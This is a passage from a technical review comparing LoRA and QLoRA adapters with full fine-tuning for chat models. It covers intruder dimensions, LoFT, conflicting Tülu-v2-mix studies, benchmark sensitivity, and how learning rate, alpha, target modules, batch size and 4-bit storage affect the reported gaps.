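The only chat-like models in the weight study were four versions of LLaMA-7B tuned on Alpaca. Two were fully fine-tuned, one had a rank-16 LoRA adapter, and one was a rank-64 QLoRA model published by Dettmers. Only the two adapter-tuned models had intruder dimensions. However, different people trained these models, so their settings were not matched.

Shuttleworth and colleagues ran the scaling experiment only on the classification, code and math models, so it is unknown whether intruder dimensions make a chat model less accurate, worse at follow-up questions or more likely to fail to follow instructions. Loss on pretraining text is also an indirect measure of these problems, because a model could become worse at predicting web pages without giving users worse answers.

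Still, the scaling method would be easy to try on a chat adapter. A developer could reduce the largest intruder dimensions by 10% or 30%, then measure its chat scores and a range of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues also suggest that, of two models that do equally well on a task, developers choose the one with fewer intruder dimensions. This comparison needs no test data, but the link between intruder dimensions and forgetting was much weaker in LLaMA-2 7B (a rank correlation of 0.59) than in the RoBERTa runs (0.97).

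### Adapters that imitate full fine-tuning

If LoRA and full fine-tuning reach different solutions partly because they update the weights differently, a better training method might bring those solutions closer together. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to do this.

Suppose that G is the gradient for W, η is the learning rate, and alpha/r is 1. A plain step of full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. If LoRA updates only B, the same kind of step changes W by

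−ηGAᵀA

This depends on an arbitrary choice. Doubling A and halving B leaves BA the same, but makes the next change to W four times as large. LoFT replaces AᵀA with a projection:

−ηGP, where P = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

For example, if A = [2 0], then AᵀA = [4 0; 0 0], so LoRA multiplies the first column of the gradient by 4 and drops the second. P is [1 0; 0 0], which leaves the first column unchanged, as in full fine-tuning. P still drops the second column, because the rank-1 adapter cannot change the second column of W while A is fixed.

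LoFT updates A and B in turn, which avoids an extra term that appears when both change at once. In LoRA, the optimizer's running averages describe past gradients in terms of an older A or B, so they become outdated as the matrices change. LoFT converts these averages at every step to match the current matrices. Without this correction, average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 74.95% to 50.64% in a rank-4 test on LLaMA-7B. At full rank, LoFT is identical to full fine-tuning with the AdamW optimizer.

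At low rank, LoFT sometimes gets close to full fine-tuning. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 29.51 with full fine-tuning, 31.75 with rank-4 LoFT and 34.80 with rank-4 LoRA. For GPT-2 Large, the figures were 19.42, 19.26 and 19.78, in the same order. On one set of medical images, LoFT's training loss followed that of full fine-tuning almost exactly from the first steps.

This shows that some of LoRA's difference from full fine-tuning comes from how it is trained rather than from its rank. But models with similar loss curves may still have different weights. LoFT also confines its update to a low rank, so it could produce intruder dimensions too. The tests covered common sense, images, mathematics and code, but not open-ended conversation.

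On LLaMA-7B at rank 16, the full version of LoFT took 3.23 times as long per step as LoRA and used about 26% more memory. A simpler version took 1.32 times as long and gave nearly the same accuracy.

Ordinary LoRA can also close much of the gap with a higher rank. When Tastan and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3 8B on code instructions, the simpler LoFT solved 46.0% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt at rank 8, compared with 42.1% for LoRA. At rank 64, the scores were 46.5% and 46.3%. In more than 3,000 experiments on 20 LoRA variants, He and colleagues found that plain LoRA also matched or beat most of them once its settings, above all the learning rate, were well chosen.

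## Whether full tuning wins when both are trained on the same conversations

Two research groups compared adapters with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on the same conversations, Tülu-v2-mix, and reached opposite conclusions. In the 2023 study, QLoRA fell well behind full fine-tuning. In the 2024 study, ordinary LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a chat test, even at rank 16.

Tülu-v2-mix has 326,154 examples. About a third are conversations that users had with ChatGPT and shared online. The rest include volunteers' conversations from OASST1, instructions with answers by GPT-4, programming exercises and 100,000 examples from FLAN v2. Examples average 1,097 tokens, for a total of roughly 360 million. The dataset is much larger and more varied than the one used to train Guanaco.

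### QLoRA behind full fine-tuning in 2023

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington fully fine-tuned Llama-2 models of three sizes on this collection. They also trained rank-64 QLoRA adapters on it, hoping to save computation. These are some of the scores, with higher being better throughout:

| Test | 7B: full / QLoRA | 13B: full / QLoRA | 70B: full / QLoRA |
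|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 / 56.1 | 78.9 / 65.6 | 86.6 / 78.6 |
| GSM8K (math) | 34.0 / 20.5 | 46.0 / 36.0 | 73.0 / 64.5 |
| HumanEval (code, 10 attempts) | 36.9 / 31.7 | 49.0 / 39.1 | 68.5 / 66.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 / 48.8 | 55.4 / 54.6 | 67.3 / 67.4 |
| TydiQA (reading in several languages) | 46.4 / 49.2 | 53.2 / 54.6 | 53.6 / 60.9 |

The AlpacaEval gap is 17.8 points at 7B and still 8 points at 70B. Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain either gap. With 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points at 7B and 1.9 at 70B, even if the two models' results are treated as independent.

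QLoRA and full fine-tuning score nearly the same on MMLU, as expected from the QLoRA paper. QLoRA does better on TydiQA at every model size because full fine-tuning lost more of the pretrained model's ability. The untuned 70B model scored 62.6 on TydiQA, and the Tülu collection is mostly English.

Ivison and colleagues report that full fine-tuning's average lead over eight tests shrinks from 10% at 7B to 3% at 70B, but two entries in their comparison look wrong. The fully tuned 7B model is listed at 40.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. Elsewhere the paper lists that model at 50.2 and gives 40.8 as the score of a model trained on an older data mixture. The 70B average is also a point too high for the scores it summarizes. With both entries corrected, full fine-tuning leads by 6.5 points at 7B, 3.6 at 13B and 1.4 at 70B, so the gap shrinks even faster than they report.

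Model size may not be the only reason. The full fine-tuning runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ at 7B and 13B but 1 × 10⁻⁵ at 70B, while the QLoRA settings list a single rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴. The adapter's rate was therefore five times the full fine-tuning rate for the two smaller models and ten times for the largest. Thinking Machines later found that a ratio of about ten works best.

### LoRA level with full fine-tuning in 2024

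Biderman and colleagues trained only the 7B model on Tülu-v2-mix, with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on a 16-bit model. They tested each one after two, four and six passes over the data. Their MT-bench scores are:

| | 2 passes | 4 passes | 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 5.681 | 5.997 | 5.712 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 5.597 | 5.725 | 5.944 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5.788 | 5.834 | 5.894 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.825 | 5.838 | 5.862 |

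The untuned model scores 2.74, so both methods made it a far better chatbot. The smallest adapter has the best score in the table, but this is probably luck. The rank-16 model gained 0.3 points between two and four training passes and then lost nearly all of that gain, which is hard to explain by anything it learned.

MMLU scores were also close, all between 49.1% and 50.9%, with no consistent ordering by rank. On GSM8K, smaller adapters generally did worse. After two passes, rank 16 scored 25.1%, rank 64 28.5%, rank 256 29.6% and full fine-tuning 32.4%. The order was the same after six passes, with smaller gaps. After four passes, rank 256 had the highest GSM8K score in the experiment, 33.5%, and rank 16 was slightly ahead of rank 64.

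Full fine-tuning also learned faster. After two passes it had the highest score on all three tests and on the measure of retained ability that the group used for its code and math models. The adapters needed about four passes to catch up. An adapter saves only about a third of the computation per pass, so training one for twice as many passes takes more computation in total than full fine-tuning.

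The retention scores suggest that forgetting is a minor problem in chat tuning of ordinary length. After two passes, full fine-tuning scored 0.660 and the adapters scored between 0.649 and 0.653. After four, ranks 16 and 64 were ahead of full fine-tuning by half a point or less. The difference became large only after six passes, when rank 16 scored 0.657 and full fine-tuning scored 0.621.

These results also fit poorly with the capacity estimate. By Thinking Machines' estimate, a rank-16 adapter on this model has room for about 80 million response tokens. Unless responses make up less than a quarter of Tülu-v2-mix, the adapter should have run out of capacity. That may have happened on math, but there is no sign of it on MT-bench.

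### What could explain the conflict

The two groups' fully fine-tuned models were much alike on the tests they shared. After two passes, Biderman's scored 50.7% on MMLU and 32.4% on GSM8K, and Ivison's scored 50.4% and 34.0%. The rank-64 adapters were not alike. On GSM8K, the 2024 adapter scored between 27.0% and 29.5%, while the 2023 one scored 20.5%. The prompts differed somewhat, and the 2023 scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of only 200 questions. Even so, most of the disagreement on GSM8K seems to come from the adapters, which differed in several ways:

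| | 2023 QLoRA | 2023 full | 2024 LoRA | 2024 full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of frozen weights | 4-bit | – | 16-bit | – |
| Rank | 64 | – | 16, 64, 256 | – |
| Multiplier (alpha/r) | 0.25 | – | 2 | – |
| Learning rate (7B) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Maximum example length, tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

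Rank alone can't explain the conflict, because both groups trained rank-64 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix. Too few passes over the data can't explain it either, because the QLoRA adapters were trained for five, more than the 2024 adapters needed.

Precision is harder to rule out as a cause of the gaps. The QLoRA paper found that 4-bit storage made almost no difference to an adapter's MMLU score, and the MMLU gap in the 2023 study is small. But the QLoRA experiment did not include AlpacaEval or GSM8K, where the 2023 study's gaps are largest.

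The multiplier is a plausible cause. Both groups' adapters had the same nominal learning rate, but a given change in BA had eight times as much effect on the weights in the 2024 study. Ivison and colleagues tried other QLoRA settings in smaller experiments and kept the best ones that fitted their computing budget. Biderman and colleagues chose their learning rates after a sweep for each method. They also used a different optimizer, LionW, so the learning rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

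In the 2023 comparison, the fully tuned models also saw longer examples than the QLoRA models, and the group trained the two sets on different hardware with different software. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

The effect of precision cannot be separated from the effects of the multiplier, the optimizer and the other settings in the published runs, because they all changed together. It would help a great deal to train two more adapters on the 7B model, a 16-bit one with the 2023 settings and a 4-bit one with the 2024 settings. Each would need both AlpacaEval and MT-bench scores, because the 2024 study has no AlpacaEval results and the 2023 study gives no MT-bench score for QLoRA.

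### Two chat tests that can disagree

The missing scores matter because two models can differ widely on one test and hardly at all on another. When Ivison and colleagues followed full fine-tuning with a round of DPO, the 7B model's AlpacaEval score rose from 73.9 to 85.1, but its MT-bench score barely changed, from 6.30 to 6.27.

So the QLoRA model might have looked fine on MT-bench, or the 2024 adapters might have looked poor on AlpacaEval. The DPO model's answers were 15% longer on average, and this version of AlpacaEval predates Dubois and colleagues' correction for length. Part of the 17.8-point gap could likewise come from QLoRA giving shorter answers, but the 2023 study doesn't report their length.

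But a difference between the tests would not explain why the two groups' adapters scored so differently on GSM8K. At least some of the conflict must come from how each group trained or tested its adapters.

### How large a gap MT-bench can detect

Biderman and colleagues note that every adapter scored within one standard error of the fully fine-tuned model on MT-bench, but that the test has only 80 questions and its grades vary a lot. Such a test could miss a real gap, so this result is weak evidence that adapters match full fine-tuning.

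*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would usually reveal. For two models that answer the same questions, it is about

2.8 × s/√n

where n is the number of graded answers and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' grades on the same question. The factor of 2.8 applies if researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

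The 2024 study does not publish s, but a rough value follows from what it does publish. The largest gap between an adapter and the fully tuned model is 0.228, so one standard error must be at least that large. With 160 answers, the grades then have a standard deviation of at least 0.228 × √160 = 2.9. If the two models' grades have a correlation of 0.5, which is an assumption, s is also 2.9, and the minimum detectable effect is

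2.8 × 2.9/√160 = 0.64

The smallest gap that MT-bench can reliably detect is larger than the 0.4-point difference between the fully fine-tuned Tülu models of 7 and 13 billion weights, which scored 6.30 and 6.70. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.2 would take about 1,650 answers, ten times as many as MT-bench has. The smallest detectable gap may be somewhat larger than estimated, because the two answers in a conversation are not independent.

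The fully fine-tuned baseline is uncertain for the same reason. Its best score was 5.862, while Ivison and colleagues reported 6.30 for the same pretrained model and data. If the 2024 run was really that much weaker, the adapters matched a weak baseline. But chance could also produce a gap of 0.44, and the model was not weak on MMLU or GSM8K.

Averaging across all the checkpoints makes the case for LoRA a little stronger. The nine adapter scores average 5.80 and the three full fine-tuning scores average 5.84. Averaging reduces the randomness from individual answers, but not from the choice of questions, because all the models answered the same 80. LoRA is therefore unlikely to be much worse on these questions, but it could be modestly worse.

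*LoRA-Pro* (2024) also found that MT-bench hardly distinguishes training methods. It describes a variant of LoRA whose training steps more closely resemble those of full fine-tuning. At rank 8, the variant beat ordinary LoRA by 15.49 points on GSM8K after math training, but by only 0.11 on MT-bench after training on 52,000 instructions. Full fine-tuning did unexpectedly badly on MT-bench. The paper suggests overfitting as the cause, but the rank-32 variant's score of 5.57 had a spread of 0.51, so noise could explain much of full fine-tuning's poor result.

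*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced a better chat test than MT-bench, called Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses 500 difficult prompts chosen from real user requests. It compared both tests with Chatbot Arena's human votes. MT-bench ranked models in nearly the same order as the votes, with a correlation of 89.9%. On a stricter measure, which gives credit only when the test and the votes both separate two models with confidence and in the same order, MT-bench scored 22.6% and Arena-Hard-Auto 90.8%.

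Newer tests still cannot separate every pair of models. In *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024), the length-corrected AlpacaEval separated 73.33% of model pairs with confidence, and Arena-Hard separated 80%. Those pairs came from different developers, and two versions of one model trained on the same conversations are likely to be much closer. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that there is still no standard for reporting a score gap together with the smallest gap the test can detect.

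Researchers can detect smaller differences between models without adding questions to a test by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the grades. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

### Smaller comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons on other conversation and instruction data have had mixed results, and several are hard to interpret. In O'Neill and colleagues' Baseten experiments, adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on the judged tasks, but those tasks were narrow.

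Hu and colleagues had expected full fine-tuning to beat a small adapter when the task is in a new language. *LLiMba* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with four adapters for teaching a 3-billion-weight model to follow instructions in Sardinian, and the project chose a rank-256 adapter for the released model. That adapter uses rsLoRA, which divides alpha by √r instead of r. However, all five runs started from a model that had already continued its pretraining on Sardinian, so the adapter had to learn only how to answer in the language.

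Full fine-tuning clearly beat LoRA in *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which trained a model on questions and answers drawn from industrial technical reports. LoRA made no significant difference, while full fine-tuning raised accuracy on one measure from 28.5% to 42%. The paper concludes that LoRA can align a model's behaviour but cannot affect its knowledge. That is too strong, since Tan and colleagues got adapters to memorize random numbers, but the result fits the idea that adapters do worst when the training data contains a lot that the pretrained model doesn't know.

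*DeepThink* (2025) found the opposite, with its QLoRA models giving much more relevant answers than its fully fine-tuned ones. But the QLoRA runs started from Mistral 7B Instruct, which already had chat training, while the full fine-tuning runs started from the pretrained Mistral 7B. Because the starting models differed, the result is very weak evidence about the two methods.

### Conversations that follow a procedure

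The strongest recent evidence against adapters comes from conversations where the assistant must follow a procedure. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on travel booking, Zoom technical support, and insurance claims.

Each procedure is a flowchart whose boxes are turns by the agent or the user. The arrows between boxes can carry conditions, such as whether the customer has supplied all the documents. Every path ends in a final state, such as a resolved claim or a transfer to a human. The travel and Zoom flowcharts have 14 boxes each. The insurance flowchart has 55, with 2,381 different paths that never repeat a box.

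Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training conversations by following sampled paths through the flowcharts. There were 1,912 for travel, 6,264 for Zoom and 2,700 for insurance. The tuned models saw only the conversations and had to work out the procedure from them. For the test, Claude played a user who did not know the flowchart, in 200 scenarios for each model. It then graded the conversations from 1 to 5 on task success, accuracy, consistency, handling of unexpected turns and naturalness. GPT-4.1 graded them again with the same instructions. The averages over the five criteria are:

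| Procedure and model | Judge | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, Qwen2.5-3B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.34 | 2.03 | 4.28 |
| Travel, Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4.1 | 3.31 | 2.86 | 4.15 |
| Zoom, Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.64 | 3.69 | 4.53 |
| Zoom, Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | 3.97 | 3.99 | 4.19 |
| Insurance, Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.45 | 2.69 | 4.62 |
| Insurance, Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 4.21 |

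Unlike the MT-bench differences, most of these gaps are far too large to be noise. On insurance, Claude's average grade for task success was 2.10 for the rank-128 adapter and 4.47 for full fine-tuning. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 added only 0.20. The adapters usually got to the end of a conversation. On travel, they reached a final state at least 95% of the time, but often by skipping a decision or missing information they needed.

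The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4.1 scored insurance task success at 3.33 for rank 128 and 4.17 for full fine-tuning, a gap about a third as large as the one in Claude's scores. On Zoom, the average gap in GPT-4.1's scores nearly disappears. Dennis and colleagues explain that Claude penalized contradictory and invented details, while GPT-4.1 mostly checked whether the agent had gone through the steps. Claude had also written the training data and simulated the user, so it may have given higher scores to the model whose output was most like its own. Still, GPT-4.1 rated full fine-tuning higher on every criterion, in every domain and at every rank.

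The training settings are a bigger worry. The adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices, and alpha was 2r, as recommended. But Dennis and colleagues trained every adapter at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ without searching for a better one, because that rate is standard practice and ten times their rate for full fine-tuning. When Biderman and colleagues searched learning rates on code and math data, LoRA reached at least 90% of its best score at only one of the rates they tried, while full fine-tuning did so at two or three. An untested rate is therefore a bigger risk for the adapters.

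It is also unclear how long the graded adapters trained. For full fine-tuning, the group kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out conversations, which came after two to four passes. They do not say how they chose the adapter checkpoints, but their description of the travel adapters lists 20 passes. The rank-32 travel adapter's held-out loss was lowest after three passes and then rose. If the graded adapters trained for all 20, the study compared overfitted adapters with a fully tuned model taken at its lowest held-out loss. Overfitting might also explain why the travel scores got worse at higher ranks, since a larger adapter can memorize more.

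It is also surprising that the rank-32 adapter's held-out loss fell to 0.81, while full fine-tuning never got below 0.89. An adapter too small to store the conversations should have had the higher loss. Dennis and colleagues argue that the adapter learned to predict common phrasing but not which step comes next. They may well be right, because the few tokens that decide whether the agent asks for a missing document or approves the claim hardly affect the average loss. But the argument holds only if the loss and the grades come from the same checkpoint.

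Dennis and colleagues' other main argument is about the weights. They calculated how much of the squared size of the full fine-tuning update the best possible adapter could copy. At rank 128, the share was 42.5% for travel, 50.8% for Zoom and 43.0% for insurance. The MLP matrices were the hardest to copy. They conclude that no learning rate or optimizer could fix the problem, since the adapters would always miss more than half of the update.

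An adapter may produce the right behaviour without copying the full fine-tuning update, so being unable to copy all of it does not necessarily make the adapter worse. In the travel results, going from rank 16 to rank 128 raised the share of the update that an adapter could copy from 16.6% to 42.5%, but Claude's grade for task success fell from 2.50 to 2.10. If the missing part of the update were the main problem, the larger adapter should have done better.

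It is also unclear whether more complex procedures need a higher rank. Dennis and colleagues stress that the gap is largest on insurance, the most complex procedure. At rank 128, however, the gap is larger on travel by both judges' grades, though travel has about a quarter as many boxes. The travel model was also smaller and trained on fewer conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of complexity.

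Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only customer-service procedures and Qwen models, and that giving the MLP matrices a higher rank than the others might narrow the gap. A rerun should start with a learning-rate search for both methods. Every checkpoint should be chosen by how well the model handles a separate set of simulated customers, because held-out loss predicted the models' behaviour so poorly.

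## Whether training settings explain the reported gaps

Dennis and colleagues trained all their adapters at one untested learning rate, and much LoRA research has the same weakness. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers that propose improved versions of LoRA. In 46 of them, the researchers tried fewer than three learning rates for plain LoRA, the baseline they claimed to beat. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank. Comparisons with full fine-tuning can have the same flaw, so a reported gap may come from a badly chosen setting rather than the adapter's low rank.

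### Learning rate

Adapters need a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate for each method on 14 Llama and Qwen models, all trained on Tulu3. The best rate varied with the model's family and width, but LoRA's was consistently about 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA's best rate also changed less than twofold between ranks 4 and 512.

There is no good explanation for why LoRA's best learning rate is about 10 times full fine-tuning's. Thinking Machines' theoretical estimate of this ratio is the model's width divided by twice alpha, which gives 64 for a width of 4096 and an alpha of 32. The tenfold rule is therefore empirical and approximate. In Biderman and colleagues' search on Llama-2-7B, the ratio was 10 on code and 20 on math. Thinking Machines also has anecdotal evidence for a ratio of about 15 in runs of under 100 steps. The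 adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so changes to its A matrix have almost no effect at first, and a short run ends before the adapter is learning at full speed.

Using the same learning rate for adapters and full fine-tuning can greatly reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained rank-128 adapters for Gemma-3-1B on 100,000 math problems at 12 learning rates. With 64 examples per batch, accuracy averaged 20.5% at the best rate, 6.3 × 10⁻⁴. It was 13.2% at a tenth of that rate and zero at ten times it.

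If researchers train an adapter at the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, it will seem to learn much less. It will probably also forget less and change fewer token probabilities, because it has moved less from the pretrained model. If they use the adapter's rate for full fine-tuning, the steps will be about ten times too large, and the adapter will seem better. Either problem could have affected Ghosh and colleagues' comparison.

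Biderman and colleagues describe an exhaustive search for each method's settings, but they list the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵, for LoRA and full fine-tuning in continued pretraining on code. That rate may have been too low for LoRA, which would account for part of the large gap on code. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because on mathematical web pages they used a rate four times as high for LoRA, and full fine-tuning still finished nine points ahead on GSM8K.

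The clearest demonstration comes from a task outside chat. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, repeating most runs with 15 random seeds. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was two to three points more accurate than LoRA. For one model, an encoder that outputs a label instead of writing text, they then used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method, and the two methods became equivalent within a margin set in advance. They did not run this search for the text-generating model, which is more like a chatbot.

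### How exact the learning rate has to be

Researchers disagree about whether LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. In Biderman and colleagues' search, LoRA's score rose with the learning rate until training diverged, so only one rate worked well, compared with several for full fine-tuning. But in reinforcement learning on math problems, Thinking Machines found that LoRA did well over a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning.

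Both findings may be right, since one concerns supervised training and the other reinforcement learning. Biderman and colleagues also ran their search with alpha set to 32, which they considered too low for the rank, so better settings might have widened the range that worked well.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that LoRA is not always so sensitive to the learning rate in supervised training. In the Gemma runs with 64 examples per batch, three neighbouring rates, spanning a factor of about three, gave at least 90% of the best score. However, setting the rate too high did much more harm than setting it too low. Accuracy fell from 20.5% to 15.7% at a rate 5.6 times too low, and to 1.5% at a rate 5.6 times too high. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest rate that still trains stably, which gets the best performance from an adapter but means that a slightly higher rate could make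 training unstable.

A chat-related test can fail to show the effect of a poorly chosen learning rate. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B on Alpaca and tested it on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. LoRA scored between 26.6% and 28.2% at all six learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, then dropped to 15.3% at 2 × 10⁻³. The model had probably hardly changed at the lowest rate, yet it scored about as well as at the next five, so IFEval may measure little of what a model learns from Alpaca. The flat scores are therefore weak evidence that the learning rate doesn't matter.

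### Alpha

With a fixed alpha, the multiplier alpha/r shrinks as the rank rises. One remedy is to set alpha to 2r. Another is rsLoRA, which Kalajdzievski (2023) proposed in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* and which divides alpha by the square root of r. These rules give very different multipliers:

| Rule | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha = 32, divided by r | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
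| Alpha = 2r, divided by r | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Alpha = 32, divided by √r (rsLoRA) | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The first step of plain gradient descent shows the reason for the square root. Let γ be the multiplier, η the learning rate and G the gradient for W. B starts at zero and its gradient is γGAᵀ, so after one step the weights have changed by

γBA = −ηγ²GAᵀA

A has r random rows, so AᵀA grows in proportion to r, and the size of the change is proportional to γ²r. With γ = alpha/r, γ²r equals alpha²/r, which is 16 times smaller at rank 256 than at rank 16 for the same alpha. With γ = alpha/√r, γ²r equals alpha² at every rank. *Starjob* (2025), which uses rsLoRA to train a model for scheduling jobs, describes the more general result that only scaling by 1/√r keeps the updates stable throughout training as the rank grows without limit.

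Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 with ordinary LoRA and rsLoRA on 20,000 instructions at ranks from 4 to 2048. Ordinary LoRA performed nearly the same at every rank, while rsLoRA improved as the rank rose. But the experiment used a default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. At rank 2048, rsLoRA scales the adapter's output by √2048, or about 45, times as much as ordinary LoRA does, so some of the improvement may come from larger steps at a learning rate that was too low for ordinary LoRA.

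Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also changes the calculation. It divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so the first step moves every number in B by about η, whatever γ is. The expected change to the weights is then proportional to γr, so ordinary LoRA already keeps that change the same at every rank, as in Thinking Machines' early loss curves.

The choice of alpha can also affect results. Biderman and colleagues trained rank-256 adapters on code with alpha at 32, 256 and 512. An alpha of 512, twice the rank, did much better than the other two values at every learning rate they tried. Raising the learning rate to make up for a low alpha often made training unstable. They suspect that rank made no difference in the QLoRA experiments because alpha stayed fixed as the rank changed.

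Thinking Machines explains why the learning rate can't fully replace alpha. With Adam, the course of training depends on two quantities:

alpha × (starting scale of A) × (learning rate of B)

(starting scale of A) / (learning rate of A)

For a given initialization, the size of LoRA's early updates depends on alpha times the learning rate of matrix B, while the learning rate of matrix A determines roughly how many steps it takes to change A substantially. If a developer raises alpha from 32 to 512 and cuts both learning rates to a sixteenth, the early updates stay the same size, but A takes 16 times as many steps to change. Lowering only A's learning rate would have the same effect. LoRA+, a variant of LoRA, uses this principle by giving B a higher learning rate than A.

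Thinking Machines kept alpha at 32 because its researchers tried other settings and could not improve on it. This conflicts with the result on code from Biderman and colleagues. The two groups used different data and different measures of success, and Biderman and colleagues used the LionW optimizer, so it is hard to say which difference matters. The safest evidence for comparing ranks comes from experiments that searched alpha and the learning rate together.

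### Target modules

Adapters on the attention matrices alone do worse than adapters on the MLP matrices, even with a similar number of trainable parameters. In Thinking Machines' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices (0.24 billion parameters) reached a lower loss than a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices (0.25 billion). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further benefit.

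The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, on a small set of reasoning examples, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. Biderman and colleagues also found it on code, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. In the QLoRA paper, attention-only adapters were also the worst choice, but adapting every matrix beat adapting the MLP matrices alone. Adapting every matrix is the safer choice, since none of the three groups found that it did worse.

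Thinking Machines' explanation is that dot products between tokens' gradients shape early training, and the MLP matrices, which hold most of the weights, contribute most to those dot products. An attention-only adapter leaves out the MLP contribution, however high its rank.

Even an adapter on "all" matrices usually leaves out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token probabilities at the output. Biderman and colleagues did not test training these layers fully alongside the adapter, but they mention open-source work suggesting that it can help. Training them adds about 200 million parameters to a 7B model and requires a learning rate 2 to 10 times lower than the adapter's.

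Adapter placement is a good reason to distrust older results with attention-only adapters, but it can't explain the main disagreements over chat, because the two Tülu studies and Dennis and colleagues all adapted both attention and MLP matrices.

### Batch size

Batch size is the number of examples averaged over in each training step. Thinking Machines trained on 10,000 reasoning examples with several batch sizes and found that large batches hurt LoRA's loss more than full fine-tuning's. The gap between the two losses was small and shrank during training with batches of 32, but it persisted with larger batches, and raising the rank did not close it. Thinking Machines suspects that the product BA is harder to optimize than a full matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can largely avoid the problem by using them.

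In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied the effect of batch size on Llama-2-7B's accuracy, using 100,000 math problems and a separate learning-rate search for each batch size. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10%. Accuracy stopped improving below a certain batch size, so they dispute the rule that smaller is always better.

Part of the effect of batch size comes from the number of training steps. One pass over 100,000 examples takes 6,250 steps with batches of 16 but 391 with batches of 256. Lee and Lee therefore repeated the experiment with a fixed number of steps, and batch size still mattered. The best batch size depended on the amount of data, but hardly on the rank or on whether the model had 7 or 13 billion weights. They recommend searching for the best batch size with a smaller model and a low rank, but on the full dataset.

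They support this with a calculation for a simple linear model. The gradient noise scale, a rough estimate of the largest useful batch, comes out at

rN / (r − 2)

for N training examples. This is 1.07N at rank 32 and 1.01N at rank 256, so the amount of data matters far more than the rank. The labels in this model are random, however, so the formula says little about real conversations.

Lee and colleagues consider batch size much less important than the learning rate. In their Gemma experiments, plain LoRA's best accuracy was between 20.0% and 20.5% with batches of 16, 64 and 128. The best learning rate rose with batch size, from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, so changing either one means retuning the other. With batches of 256 or more, accuracy fell even at the best learning rate. The two studies both found that very large batches hurt adapters, but neither compared adapters with full fine-tuning.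 The evidence that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning comes from Thinking Machines.

Batch size could help explain why LoRA needed more passes over the data than full fine-tuning in Biderman and colleagues' math instruction experiments, which used batches of 768. A smaller batch might have reduced LoRA's disadvantage. Their code and Tülu experiments used batches of 192, so batch size probably had a smaller effect there.

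### The 4-bit frozen model

How 4-bit storage affects quality is harder to isolate. The QLoRA paper's MMLU results can't rule out a loss of chat quality. The 2023 Tülu comparison can't show that 4-bit storage causes such a loss, because low precision was not its adapters' only disadvantage. For its 7B model, alpha times the learning rate was 16 × 10⁻⁴. Thinking Machines' settings (an alpha of 32 and ten times the full fine-tuning rate) would have given 64 × 10⁻⁴. If A started at the same scale in both cases, the first updates in the Tülu comparison were a quarter as large as those settings would have produced. Smaller updates could lower chat and math scores even with a 16-bit frozen model.

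### Whether improved versions of LoRA keep their advantage

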